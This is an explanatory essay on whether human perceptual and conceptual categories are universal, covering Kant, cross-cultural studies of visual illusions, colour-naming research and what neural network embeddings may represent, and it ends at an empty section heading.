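# Are human perceptual and conceptual categories universal, and do they limit what AI systems can represent?

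## What does it mean for a category to be universal?

People sort things into categories, treating a robin and an ostrich as birds, a plum and a marble as round, and last Tuesday and the day they were born as past. Philosophers have long asked whether everyone sorts the world in the same way, and since the twentieth century linguists, anthropologists and psychologists have investigated it. AI raises the further question of whether systems that learn mostly from pictures, text and labels produced by people adopt human categories or form their own. Answering either question clearly requires defining "universal", because researchers use the word for claims of very different strength.

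### Categories and concepts

A *category* is a grouping, such as birds, under which different things count as the same in perception, thought or language. A *representation* is an internal state that a system uses and that carries information about something. One example is the pattern of brain activity that a passing bird causes in a walker and that makes her look up. A *concept* is a representation, in a mind or a machine, that sorts things and can also serve in reasoning. Someone with the concept of a bird can class an unfamiliar creature as a bird and conclude that it probably hatched from an egg. A *conceptual scheme* is the system of concepts with which a thinker describes the world. Modern zoology classes birds as animals and separates them from bats, while another scheme might group birds and bats together as things that fly and leave out the ostrich. The philosopher Donald Davidson's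 *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, which attacks the idea, lists "systems of categories that give form to the data of sensation" among the usual descriptions of conceptual schemes.

Having a category doesn't require having a concept of it. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they don't need a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking. Many theorists also require that a concept combine freely with others, so that anyone who can think that robins sing and that ostriches run can also think that ostriches sing. Researchers who study animals often use a looser standard, and say an animal has a concept when its behaviour generalises across a category. A pigeon that learned to peck at pictures of trees, including trees new to it, would meet this standard, but might have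 only a category by the stricter one.

Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options: a mental representation, an ability (such as telling birds from other things and drawing conclusions about them), or an abstract object like the meaning of a word. The first view is the default in cognitive science and the easiest to apply to machines, whose internal states researchers can inspect.

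Two people can share a concept but associate quite different information with it. A hunter and a parrot-keeper may agree on which animals are birds but on little else about them. Calling birds a universal category means that people everywhere group the same animals as birds, even if they disagree about what birds are like or what they are good for.

### Four claims under one word

The most modest claim of universality is that all humans draw a given distinction, whatever their language or way of life. Even this claim is often false. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the distinction between cutting and breaking is not universal across cultures, though it feels obvious to English speakers. People in different cultures do seem to organise ways of moving about, such as walking and running, along shared dimensions. The evidence is limited because most psychologists recruit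 their subjects from the towns around their universities.

A stronger claim is that many other animals draw the distinction too. An even stronger claim is that any learner in our world would arrive at it, whatever its body or ancestry, given enough experience and some need to predict what happens next. The strongest claim covers every possible thinker, including those in worlds quite unlike ours.

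None of the weaker claims implies the next stronger one. Take the category of solid objects, meaning things that hold together, move as a whole and continue to exist when hidden. Even if every human has this category, dogs and crows may not, since the capacity might have evolved in the human line after it split from theirs. Even if dogs and crows have it too, all three species share an ancestor and the same general kind of eye, so they may have inherited a way of sorting that a differently built learner would never acquire. A creature that lived by tasting chemicals in open water, or a program whose only input was a record of air pressure, might predict everything it needed to without singling out solid objects. Even if these learners would eventually form the category, because solid bodies leave traces in almost everything, that would depend on their world containing solid bodies, and a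 thinker in a universe of drifting gas would have nothing to put in the category.

The claims also need different evidence. Cross-cultural studies can support the claim about humans, and experiments on other species can support the claim about animals. To show that any learner would arrive at a category, researchers need to find it in learners that did not get it from a common ancestor or a common teacher, and most AI systems have learned from people. The claim about every possible thinker has to rest on argument, because no experiment could cover them all.

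All humans could share a category without its being inborn. Every community on Earth has encountered water, for example, and each could have learned to distinguish it independently. Universal agreement is still some evidence that a category develops in much the same way across normal human surroundings, and so perhaps without learning.

### Kant's division

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) gives the classic account of which parts of thought are specific to humans and which are not. Kant starts from the claim that humans have two sources of knowledge, the senses and the understanding. The senses give them *intuitions*, which are immediate representations of particular things, and the understanding lets them think about those things with concepts. Kant argued that space and time are the forms of human intuition.

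Kant argued, roughly, that space belongs to the way humans receive impressions and not to things as they are in themselves, for three reasons. First, a person must already represent space to perceive a sound as coming from somewhere else, so nobody can have derived the representation of space from such perceptions. Second, a person can think of space with nothing in it but cannot imagine there being no space at all. Third, Kant took truths of geometry, such as that space has only three dimensions, to be necessary, whereas experience could show only that nobody has yet found an exception. He argued for the same conclusion about time.

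Kant thought that all human beings share space and time as forms of intuition, but that "we cannot judge in regard to the intuitions of other thinking beings", who may or may not share these forms. He thought colours and tastes may differ even from one person to the next.

Kant used "categories" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. His categories are twelve basic concepts, which the *Critique of Pure Reason* lists in four groups: quantity (unity, plurality, totality), quality (reality, negation, limitation), relation (substance, cause, interaction) and modality (possibility, existence, necessity). Kant derived them from the forms of judgment, so that the form "if this, then that" yields the concept of cause and effect. He held that they apply for any thinker that must receive its objects through some kind of sense and think about them through concepts, even if its senses are nothing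 like ours. A divine understanding that brought objects into being by representing them would have no use for the categories.

Kant claimed that space and time are universal among humans, and that quantity and cause are close to universal among all possible thinkers, but he did not claim that colour is universal. He added that the categories are empty forms that give us no knowledge beyond objects of human experience, and that nobody can explain why humans have just these and no others. Scholars still disagree about how to read his doctrine of space and time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Views on Space and Time* (2009) acknowledges, and later geometry removed much of the support he drew from Euclid. His division is still useful because it allows for a being that reasons about causes and quantities as we do but has no experience of space.

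### Inborn systems or the influence of language

Kant argued from what experience requires, whereas modern researchers mostly study how people come to have their categories. Two of their research programmes tend toward different conclusions.

The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey are the best-known proponents of *core knowledge*, the view that infants start life with a few specialised systems, including systems for objects, number and geometry. Since infants cannot answer questions, experimenters measure where they look and for how long. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, infants in their first year track things in ways that depend on assumptions about objects and agents, and newborns follow patterns arranged like a face. Some of this capacity is therefore probably unlearned. It is much less clear whether it amounts to having concepts, because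 an infant could track a ball without being able to reason about balls. Core knowledge also does not imply that all later concepts are inborn. In Carey's account of number, children build a concept that their starting systems cannot express.

*Linguistic relativity* is the view that the language people speak shapes how they think. The name goes back to the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who argued in the 1930s and 1940s that differences in grammar and vocabulary lead speakers to analyse the world differently. Few people now defend the strongest form of the view, which holds that thinking is only silent speech, partly because people seem to have concepts for which they lack a word. The milder form, which holds that a language makes some distinctions easier to notice, remember or use, is still an open hypothesis and has to be tested one category at a time.

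The core knowledge and Whorfian views can both be right about different categories, or about the same category at different ages, since a language might sharpen a distinction that infants already draw. They conflict when people have both a category and a word for it. Defenders of core knowledge expect the category to have come first, while followers of Whorf suspect that the word produced it. The useful tests therefore involve tasks that require no talking and people who lack the word, either because they are too young to speak or because their language does not have it. Number has become one of the main subjects of these tests.

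### How a machine comes to have categories

Early AI researchers built human categories into their systems by asking experts, such as doctors or engineers, how they classified things and writing the answers into a hierarchy of definitions. Otsuka (2024) recounts in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* that getting the knowledge out of the experts was one of the main obstacles. Most current systems are neural networks, which acquire their categories differently.

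A *neural network* is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. If the input is a photograph, the first list gives the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and so on, until the last layer produces, for example, one score for "bird" and another for "fish".

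The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. *Training* is the process of correcting the weights. After each photograph or small batch, the training program compares the scores with the right answers, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It may repeat this millions of times. People decide which photographs carry the label "bird", but nobody writes a definition of a bird into the system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained the same way on text, where the right answer is the next word or piece of a word.

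Somewhere between input and output, the network encodes each photograph as a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space. This list is an *embedding*. Distances between points then measure how alike the network makes two inputs. A simple measure that Otsuka discusses takes the difference between two things *a* and *b* on each dimension *i*, multiplies it by the importance *w* of that dimension, and adds up the results:

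*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ*(*a*) − *xᵢ*(*b*)|

Suppose that a robin has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a sparrow (0.8, 0.3) and a trout (0.1, 0.9), and that both dimensions have importance 1. The robin is then 0.2 from the sparrow and 1.5 from the trout. Real embeddings work the same way but have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A category is a region where points cluster, and its members need no single property in common. This fits fairly well with how people classify birds, since they recognize a penguin as a bird, but more slowly than a typical bird. Similarity under this formula also depends on which dimensions are included and how much importance each has, so two learners could see the same birds and arrange them differently without either being wrong.

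To find out what an embedding contains, researchers use a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. For example, they might show a network photographs of birds whose wingspans they know, record the embedding of each photograph, and fit a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers to estimate wingspan. If the same weights also work for birds not used in the fitting, the embedding carries information about wingspan. But the network may not use that information, and a state that the system never uses is not a representation. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly.

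### Three ways to go beyond human concepts

The claim that an AI system has gone beyond human concepts can mean at least three things. The most modest is that the system has an *unnamed concept*, one that people have no word for but could define with words they already have. People often make up such concepts, such as "things to sell at a garage sale", an example from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, or "birds that nest on buildings and sing before dawn". If such a grouping were useful to an AI system, the system would have revealed something people had overlooked, and they could learn the concept from a one-sentence definition.

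A *learnable new concept* is one that people cannot define from what they know but can acquire through examples or practice. Some philosophers have doubted that any exist, because they think learning can only rearrange concepts the learner already has. Others have replied that people can learn a new symbol and give it a new meaning through the role it comes to play in their thinking. Carey's account of how children come to understand number is the most detailed psychological case for this view, and it implies that every numerate adult has acquired at least one such concept.

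An *ungraspable concept* is one that no human could acquire by any means. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says there may be concepts humans will never acquire, either because of their intellectual limitations or because the sun will destroy humanity first. Only the first kind is ungraspable, since humans could acquire the second kind if they had more time. Peacocke thought such concepts count against treating concepts as mental representations, because a concept nobody ever has would be a representation in nobody's mind. Defenders of the representational view answer that a *type* of representation can exist without any instance of it, as a word can be possible in a language before anyone utters it. On this view, an ungraspable concept is a type that no human mind could instantiate, though an animal, an alien or a machine perhaps could.

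The three kinds of concept are hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers who find a cluster in a network's embeddings that matches no human word can try to describe it, and if that fails, they can try to teach it with examples. Success at either step shows which kind of concept it is, but failure at both is weaker evidence that people can't learn it, because a better description or teacher might succeed.

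## Do people everywhere see shapes and sizes alike?

Kant held that all humans experience space in the same form. If so, one might expect them to agree about which of two lines is longer, or whether a pattern contains circles. Psychologists have mostly tested this with visual illusions, because errors are more informative than correct answers. Two people may judge a length correctly in different ways, but if they make the same odd mistake, they probably process the picture similarly.

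### The Müller-Lyer illusion and the carpentered world

The most studied example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. On one line the fins fold back over the line, as in a double-headed arrow, and on the other they spread outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both.

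In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, most of them in Africa. Each person looked at twelve drawings, in which the difference between the two lines' lengths varied, and said which line was longer in each. Each person's score was the number of answers consistent with the illusion. College students in Evanston, Illinois, showed a large effect, but San foragers of the Kalahari seemed not to experience the illusion.

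Segall's team attributed the difference to carpentered surroundings, and the British psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a mechanism. Outspread fins make a line look like the far corner of a room, where two walls meet the ceiling and floor, while folded fins make it look like the near edge of a box. When two edges cast images of equal length on the eye, the farther edge must be longer. A visual system that takes the fins as a sign of distance will therefore make the line with outspread fins look longer and the other look shorter. On this account, people learn to read the fins this way by growing up among right-angled walls and boxes, and those who grow up elsewhere never do.

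Joseph Henrich and colleagues made the Müller-Lyer illusion their leading example in 2010, when they argued that psychology relies too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They called the illusion a by-product of cultural evolution. Henrich and Robert McCauley had already argued that most humans in history were probably not susceptible to it. If so, how long a line looks depends on where a person grew up.

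### Evidence that the illusion does not come from culture

The psychologists Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the by-product view is almost certainly false. They cite evidence from other animals, natural scenes, versions of the figure without straight lines, touch, and people born blind.

In one animal experiment, Santacà and Agrillo rewarded guppies for swimming to the longer of two lines and then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish preferred the line with the outspread fins. Other experimenters have reported the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys, horses and bearded dragons, though a study of British pet dogs found no sign of it. Captive animals often live among right angles and may learn the illusion from them, as people supposedly do. That explanation fits the guppies less well, because they grew up in a tank of gravel and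 plants with transparent walls, where they could have seen only inner corners, never the outer edge of a box. If the animal results hold up, the illusion meets the stronger standard of being common to humans and many other species, perhaps because they inherited it from a shared ancestor.

Howe and Purves scanned outdoor scenes of grass, trees and gentle slopes with a laser that recorded the distance of every point. They looked for places in the images that matched the lines and fins of the Müller-Lyer figure, then checked the real size of what was there. Patterns with outspread fins tended to come from longer objects. Scenes that included buildings showed the same bias, but not more strongly. A visual system might therefore make the line with outspread fins look longer because doing so is usually right outdoors. Amir and Firestone argue that if people learn the illusion from their surroundings,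 they could learn it just as well from hills and grass as from houses. They don't claim that the illusion actually arises this way.

The illusion also occurs without straight lines. Semicircles can replace the fins, and nine dots in three groups are enough to produce it. Faces in profile also produce it, and the effect depends on whether they look towards each other or away. Amir and Firestone acknowledge that this counts only against explanations that appeal to straight lines and sharp angles, but nearly all the cultural explanations do.

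Suzuki and Arashida tested the illusion by touch, asking blindfolded people to trace raised lines with a finger. The line with folded fins had to be 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28% when people judged by eye. A later study found that people who are more susceptible to the illusion by sight are also more susceptible by touch, which suggests a common cause. Gregory's mechanism doesn't apply to touch, because a finger running along the corner of a room never feels a flat arrow shape.

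Gandhi and colleagues studied nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts in both eyes, apparently from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and the child wore a patch over it for 48 hours. The researchers tested the children within hours of their first clear sight. All nine chose the line with the outspread fins as the longer one in every version of the figure. Henrich and colleagues later objected that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude, and that nobody had established how much the children had seen earlier in life. The objection about sample size is weak, since nine children guessing at random would all choose that line only once in 512 attempts, and each child judged several versions. The crude measure is a problem for comparing the strength of the illusion, but not for finding out whether it occurs.

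The third objection matters more, because some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark or notice movement close to their eyes. But learning the geometry of rooms takes far better vision than that. Studies of touch have also found the illusion at full strength in people blind from birth, including several who could not detect light at all. These people had presumably handled many rectangular objects, but nobody seems to have proposed how that would produce the illusion.

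### The old data

The illusion could still be stronger in some surroundings than in others, but the case for that rests on the cross-cultural data, which are shaky.

The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had tested the illusion abroad by 1901, long before Segall. He asked people to move a slide until two lines looked equal, and found a weaker illusion among Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait than among English adults. He then used a better instrument to test three groups in India: the Todas, who were herders, and the Uralis and Sholagas, who lived in thatched huts in the forest. The Todas showed a weaker effect than the English, but the Uralis and Sholagas showed the strongest effect of all. Rivers reported no statistical tests. When Amir and Firestone analysed his summary table, they found that only five of the fifteen comparisons between groups were significant. The Uralis and Sholagas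 differed significantly from the Todas, but not from the English. Rivers's results therefore don't establish that forest peoples are especially susceptible, though they are hard to reconcile with a consistent link between carpentry and the strength of the illusion.

Later comparisons in Zambia and Ghana favoured the carpentry account. A South African study went against it, finding that rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban ones and did not differ from white South Africans.

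Segall's own results fit the explanation poorly. His team estimated carpentry from one questionnaire per site, and these recorded round houses only among the Zulu and the San. Yet the Zulu were slightly more susceptible to the illusion than average. The three least susceptible groups included the Bété of Ivory Coast, whose houses had rectangular doors and windows, and workers at a South African gold mine.

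The testing was also unreliable. Some researchers worked through interpreters and could not be sure what people had understood, and one admitted wanting to correct anyone who gave an unexpected answer. The team discarded more than half the participants in some groups. One reason for excluding people was that they chose the line with outspread fins every time. They could have been confused, but a person who experienced a very strong illusion would make the same choices. With everyone included, the Zulu would have come closer to the Western groups. These flaws make the old figures a poor guide to how much the illusion varies, though they don't show that it is equally strong everywhere.

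### Circles or rectangles

In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) dispute Amir and Firestone's conclusion with newer data comparing people in the UK and US, a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages. Their best-known result concerns the Coffer figure, a black-and-white pattern in which a viewer can see either a grid of rectangles or a set of circles. In the team's preprint *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of UK and US participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of villagers from the Himba, a semi-nomadic herding people, saw only circles or saw them first.

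The researchers asked people what they saw and then whether they could see any other shapes. According to blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025), 81% of UK and US participants reported only rectangles, and none reported only circles. Among the villagers, 48% reported only circles and 48% reported circles and then rectangles. The townspeople were in between: 19% reported only circles, 67% circles and then rectangles, and 13% rectangles and then circles.

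The preprint suggests that exposure to right angles may explain the pattern, since Himba villages consist mostly of round huts. It raises the same concern about machines, because their training images also come largely from urban surroundings. But towns also differ from villages in schooling, exposure to pictures and much else, so the comparison can't show that architecture is the cause.

The UK and US participants answered an online survey, while Kroupin travelled to Namibia to test people in person, according to *Найдена причина устойчивости африканцев к зрительным иллюзиям* on the Russian news site Rambler. This difference in method might explain part of the gap between the countries, but not the gap between Namibian townspeople and villagers. In 2025 the work was available only as preprints and a one-page abstract in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society.

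### Circles among circles

Researchers have studied the Himba for longer with the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles and larger among small ones. *The ontogeny of visual context effects* (Bremner, Doherty and colleagues, 2015) compared Himba children from traditional villages with British children of the same ages. In the first experiment, 50 Himba children aged about 3 to 10 chose the larger of two orange circles on a computer screen. In most of the trials with surrounding circles, the larger orange circle sat among large grey circles and the smaller one among small grey circles, so the illusion favoured the wrong answer. A few trials reversed this arrangement to catch children who were just choosing the side with the larger grey circles. Other trials had no grey circles, to measure how well each child could judge size without them.

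The illusion was robust in the British children from the age of 7 or 8, but absent in the traditional Himba children until 9 or 10. After that, it remained weaker in the Himba group, including among adults. The urban environment had a lasting influence on Namibian children growing up in Opuwo, the nearest town.

Bremner and colleagues considered whether Himba children perceive the surrounding circles differently or are better at ignoring what is irrelevant to the task. The ability to ignore distractions keeps developing into early adulthood, so it should produce a gap that widens slowly. The gap was already stable by age 9 or 10, which favours a difference in perception. The researchers mention visual clutter in towns and experience with pictures as possible causes. Goldsmiths, University of London's *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size* emphasises schooling,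 but the comparison can't separate these influences. An earlier study linked a single visit to a town with a stronger illusion, but people had chosen whether to go, sometimes for health reasons, and further visits were not linked with any further increase.

Linnell et al. (2018) found that traditional Himba were less susceptible than Westerners to one illusion of lightness but more susceptible to another.

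### Where the two sides conflict

The two sides need not disagree about the Coffer figure. The drawing contains both shapes, so a person who reports only one is not mistaken. Which shape people notice first is also weak evidence about whether they misjudge the length of a line. Amir and Firestone suggest that cultural effects on figures with two readings may reflect attention rather than basic visual processing. Still, the difference in what people find in the same picture is large. Four in five UK and US participants did not report the circles when asked for other shapes.

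The Ebbinghaus results come closer to a conflict, but Himba adults do experience that illusion. The results suggest that people's surroundings change the illusion's strength and the age at which it appears, not that culture creates it. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* also describes a study by Michael Frank's team that found no strong difference between people in the US and China on this illusion. The Chinese participants did say more about the background than the US participants when describing pictures.

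Kroupin's other figures more directly challenge Amir and Firestone's guess that culture affects only the margins of vision. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, a wider preprint by the same team, includes the Café wall figure, in which parallel lines look tilted, and a figure in which wavy lines look like zigzags. Viewers can be wrong about these figures, and Rambler reports that most villagers saw the lines as they are while most people from industrial societies did not. If careful replications confirm this, some illusions do depend on where people live, and the guess will need revising. Amir and Firestone's case about the Müller-Lyer illusion would still stand, because it rests on evidence from guppies and blind people, not on the assumption that all illusions behave alike.

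Such replications would have to give every group the same viewing time, because people who look for longer are more likely to find a second shape, and a person filling in a survey at home may not look for as long as one sitting with an experimenter. They would also have to control for familiarity with pictures, which may also matter. Scientific American's *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, an older article about experiments in Africa, concluded that people have to learn to perceive pictures. The newly sighted children show that the Müller-Lyer illusion requires no such learning, but the Coffer figure might, because seeing its coffers (sunken ceiling panels) means finding depth in flat lines, and someone who rarely sees pictures may have less practice at that.

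Translation can also mislead. One Himba woman who saw the circles said she recognized "houses" in the picture, and a researcher used to square houses could easily have counted her answer as rectangles. Earlier studies described the Himba as having no words for geometric shapes, but Amir and Firestone point to a dictionary that lists words for circle, square and triangle, and to a 2024 study in which most Himba participants used such words for shapes like rectangles. The words may be recent, but the lack of a word probably doesn't explain why so many villagers never mentioned the rectangles.

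## Why do languages divide colours in similar ways?

The colours of a rainbow change continuously, but people group them under a small number of words. English speakers call limes and pine needles green and a clear sky blue, although nothing in the light marks where green ends. Researchers can't check a colour name against a measurement, as they can a judgment about the length of a line, so they compare languages with each other. If unrelated languages divide colours in similar places, something other than local custom must explain the similarity.

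### Berlin and Kay and the World Color Survey

In 1969 the American researchers Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in *Basic Color Terms*, a survey of 20 languages, that all languages draw on the same eleven basic colour categories, which English speakers call white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, grey, orange, purple and pink. Followers of Whorf had expected each language to divide colours in its own way. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* recounts that Berlin and Kay interviewed speakers of some of the languages and took the vocabularies of others from existing ethnographies. They also proposed that languages with few colour words first separate dark from light, then add red, then green and yellow, then blue, and then the others.

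Many of the 20 languages belonged to industrial societies, which might have borrowed their categories from each other. From 1976 to 1980 Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield therefore ran the World Color Survey on 110 unwritten languages of small, non-industrial societies. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, they interviewed 24 speakers of each language on average. Each person named the colours of 330 chips, shown one at a time in a fixed random order. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, plus ten shades from white to black.

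Statistical analyses of the survey found that categories from different languages cluster in similar parts of the colour range more than chance would predict. But languages differ greatly in how many colour words they have and where the borders between them fall. Zuni, a language of the American Southwest, uses one word for both yellow and orange. Speakers of the same language may also disagree. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had no name for many of the chips and little consensus about most of them. Familiar categories did appear in a rudimentary form when the researchers analysed the whole community's answers together. The evidence therefore shows a strong tendency towards similar colour categories, which is weaker than even the modest claim that all humans draw a given distinction.

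### Berinmo and Himba speakers

The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea use one word, *nol*, for most of what English speakers call green and blue. A second word, *wor*, covers yellow, some oranges and some greens, so the border between the two words falls within what English speakers call green. The psychologists Debi Roberson and Jules Davidoff and their colleagues used this difference to test whether language affects more than naming. They showed people a colour and, after a pause, asked them to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the pair straddled the border between green and blue. That border gave Berinmo speakers no advantage, but they did better when the pair straddled the border between *nol* and *wor*. The team later reported a similar advantage among the Himba for pairs that straddled a border in their own language.

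These results support the milder form of linguistic relativity, at least for memory. They are weaker evidence that the colours look different to the two groups, because a person can pass the test by silently naming the first colour and remembering the name. Not all comparisons of this kind find large differences. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* describes research that found many similarities and some differences between speakers of English and speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa.

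### Infants and monkeys

Infants who know no colour words offer a more direct test. Anna Skelton and colleagues studied infants aged 4 to 6 months. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* explains that they showed each infant one hue repeatedly and then a new one, with a separate group for each of 13 pairs of hues. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so an infant who looks longer at the second hue treats it as different. The researchers concluded that infants have categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

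Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, measured blood oxygen in the brains of infants aged 5 to 7 months. Alternating between green and blue produced a stronger response in areas towards the back and side of the brain than alternating between two greens. The researchers had made the two differences equal in CIELAB, a standard system of colour coordinates in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

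Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, object that infants of this age have already had months of exposure to their culture. They tested four macaques instead, since macaques have almost the same colour vision as humans but no language. A monkey saw a colour, waited for under a second, and then chose one of four options by looking at it. It was rewarded only for choosing the exact match. The researchers studied the mistakes across 209,456 trials, because if a monkey has a colour category, its mistakes should drift towards the category's centre. People show four such centres in similar tasks, and the monkeys at first seemed to share two, a peach and a teal.

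But the same drift would occur if the monkeys perceived the 64 test colours as unevenly spaced, because they would more often mistake a colour for one on the side where more colours looked similar to it. A category makes monkeys mistake an outer colour for a central one more often than the reverse, while uneven spacing makes both mistakes equally common. The biases that the monkeys shared fitted uneven spacing better. Only one monkey had a real category, which the others did not share. Garside and colleagues conclude that the capacity to form colour categories is inborn but that shared categories require something like language.

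That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the infant results, because Garside and colleagues do not explain how a four-month-old would learn the borders of words it doesn't know. However, their worry about spacing may apply to the infant studies too. CIELAB is based on adult vision, so a green and a blue that are as far apart as two greens for adults might not be for an infant.

### Colour words as compression

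Another approach starts from the purpose of colour words. A speaker wants the listener to know which colour she means, but a language with a separate word for every shade would be unmanageable. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues used information theory, the mathematics of communication, to express this trade-off as a formula.

In their model, a speaker sees a chip and forms a meaning *M*, which is a blurred idea of the colour that gives some probability to similar colours as well. She chooses a word *W*. The listener knows how speakers use words and works out how probable each colour *U* is, given the word. The researchers then measure two quantities in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *I*(*M*;*W*) is the information about the speaker's meaning that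 the word has to carry, which is the cost of the vocabulary. *I*(*W*;*U*) is how much the word tells the listener about the colour. An efficient system makes this score as low as possible:

*F* = *I*(*M*;*W*) − *β* · *I*(*W*;*U*)

The number *β* sets how much a community values accuracy relative to simplicity.

Suppose there are eight equally likely hues and, to begin with, no blur. The listener needs 3 bits to identify one, because three yes-or-no questions can separate eight possibilities. If a language has two words that each cover four hues, a word uses 1 bit and gives the listener 1 bit of information, leaving four possibilities. If it has four words that each cover two hues, a word uses 2 bits and gives the listener 2 bits, leaving two possibilities.

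Blur makes the listener gain less. Arrange the eight hues in a ring, and suppose that each meaning gives its own hue a probability of one half and each neighbour one quarter. The results are then:

| Naming system | Cost in bits | Listener's gain in bits | *F* when *β* = 2 | *F* when *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, four neighbouring hues each | 1 | 0.59 | −0.19 | −1.38 |
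| Two words for alternate hues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four words, two neighbouring hues each | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −2.75 |
| Eight words, one hue each | 3 | 1.50 | 0 | −3 |

Two words that alternate around the ring take as much effort as two that each cover half of it, but they give the listener no information, because the blur spreads each word evenly over all eight hues. No value of *β* makes such a system worthwhile. On this account, languages divide colours in similar ways because most conceivable divisions waste effort, and they differ because *β* varies. Of these five systems, the one with four words is best when *β* is 2, and the one with eight is best when *β* is 4. A single word is best whenever *β* is 1 or less, because the information that words give the listener never exceeds the effort they take.

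Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the World Color Survey and to English. Every language came close to the best possible trade-off, with an average *β* of about 1.03. (The example needs larger values because each meaning is blurred over much of its small ring.) As *β* increases slightly, new categories appear one after another, and near each transition the model predicts that speakers will disagree about the new category. Agarabi and Dyimini, two languages in the survey, both have six main categories, but Dyimini speakers largely agree on which chips are blue, while Agarabi speakers agree much less.

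To test whether any sensible system would do well by this measure, the researchers made 39 variants of each language's colour system by shifting all its categories around the hues by the same amount. In 93% of the languages, the real system did better than every variant.

The account predicts that yellow should be among the first categories to appear, but the simplest languages in the survey have black, white and red instead. The researchers also had to assume how often people need to talk about each colour, which they estimated from the naming data. When they assumed that all colours come up equally often, the languages were still nearly as efficient, but the predicted categories matched the real ones much less closely. They fitted *β* to each language afterwards, so the model does not explain why a culture settles on its particular value. The model also covers only naming, so it does not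 show whether the Berinmo remember colours differently because of their words.

### Networks that invent colour words

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether communication alone would produce efficient colour words. They trained pairs of neural networks to play a game. One network, the speaker, received a target colour from the survey's chips and sent one of 1,024 initially meaningless words. The other, the listener, received the word and two colours and had to pick the target. The training did not reward a small vocabulary.

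The researchers varied how similar the two colours could be, on the hypothesis that people in industrial societies have to distinguish more goods that differ only slightly in shade. In all 60 games that the networks learned to play well, their colour words were about as simple and efficient as those of human languages. Games that required finer distinctions led to more complex vocabularies, but these stayed within the human range. When the researchers let the networks send continuously varying signals instead of separate words, the systems became more complex and eventually less efficient. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour naming does not depend on human biology and is a general property of communication with discrete words.

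This conclusion is too strong if it extends to where the borders fall. The networks received each colour as CIELAB coordinates, and the researchers also used CIELAB distances to choose the pairs of colours and to score the resulting words, so the experiment relied on a model of human vision at three points. In the ring of eight hues, moving every border one place changes neither the complexity of the naming system nor how much the listener learns, because the hues are evenly spaced and equally common. Efficiency alone therefore cannot favour one position over another. Real languages can be more efficient than their shifted variants only because the chips lie unevenly in CIELAB or because some colours come up more often. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that the structure of the meaning space is the only part of their analysis specific to colour. A species with different eyes could name colours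 just as efficiently with quite different categories.

Other simulations also suggest that the colour space matters. In *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) found that simulated agents developed categories like those in the survey when their stimuli reflected the constraints of human vision. But such stimuli may not be enough to make communicating agents name colours much as people do. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that neural networks matched human colour naming more closely when they both communicated and passed their words on to new learners than when they did only one of these.

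Macaques have nearly the same colour vision as people but no shared colour categories, so people probably divide colours into categories in order to communicate, and place the borders where the colour space makes them easy to draw. The infant studies are the main difficulty for this view.

### Colour names in language models

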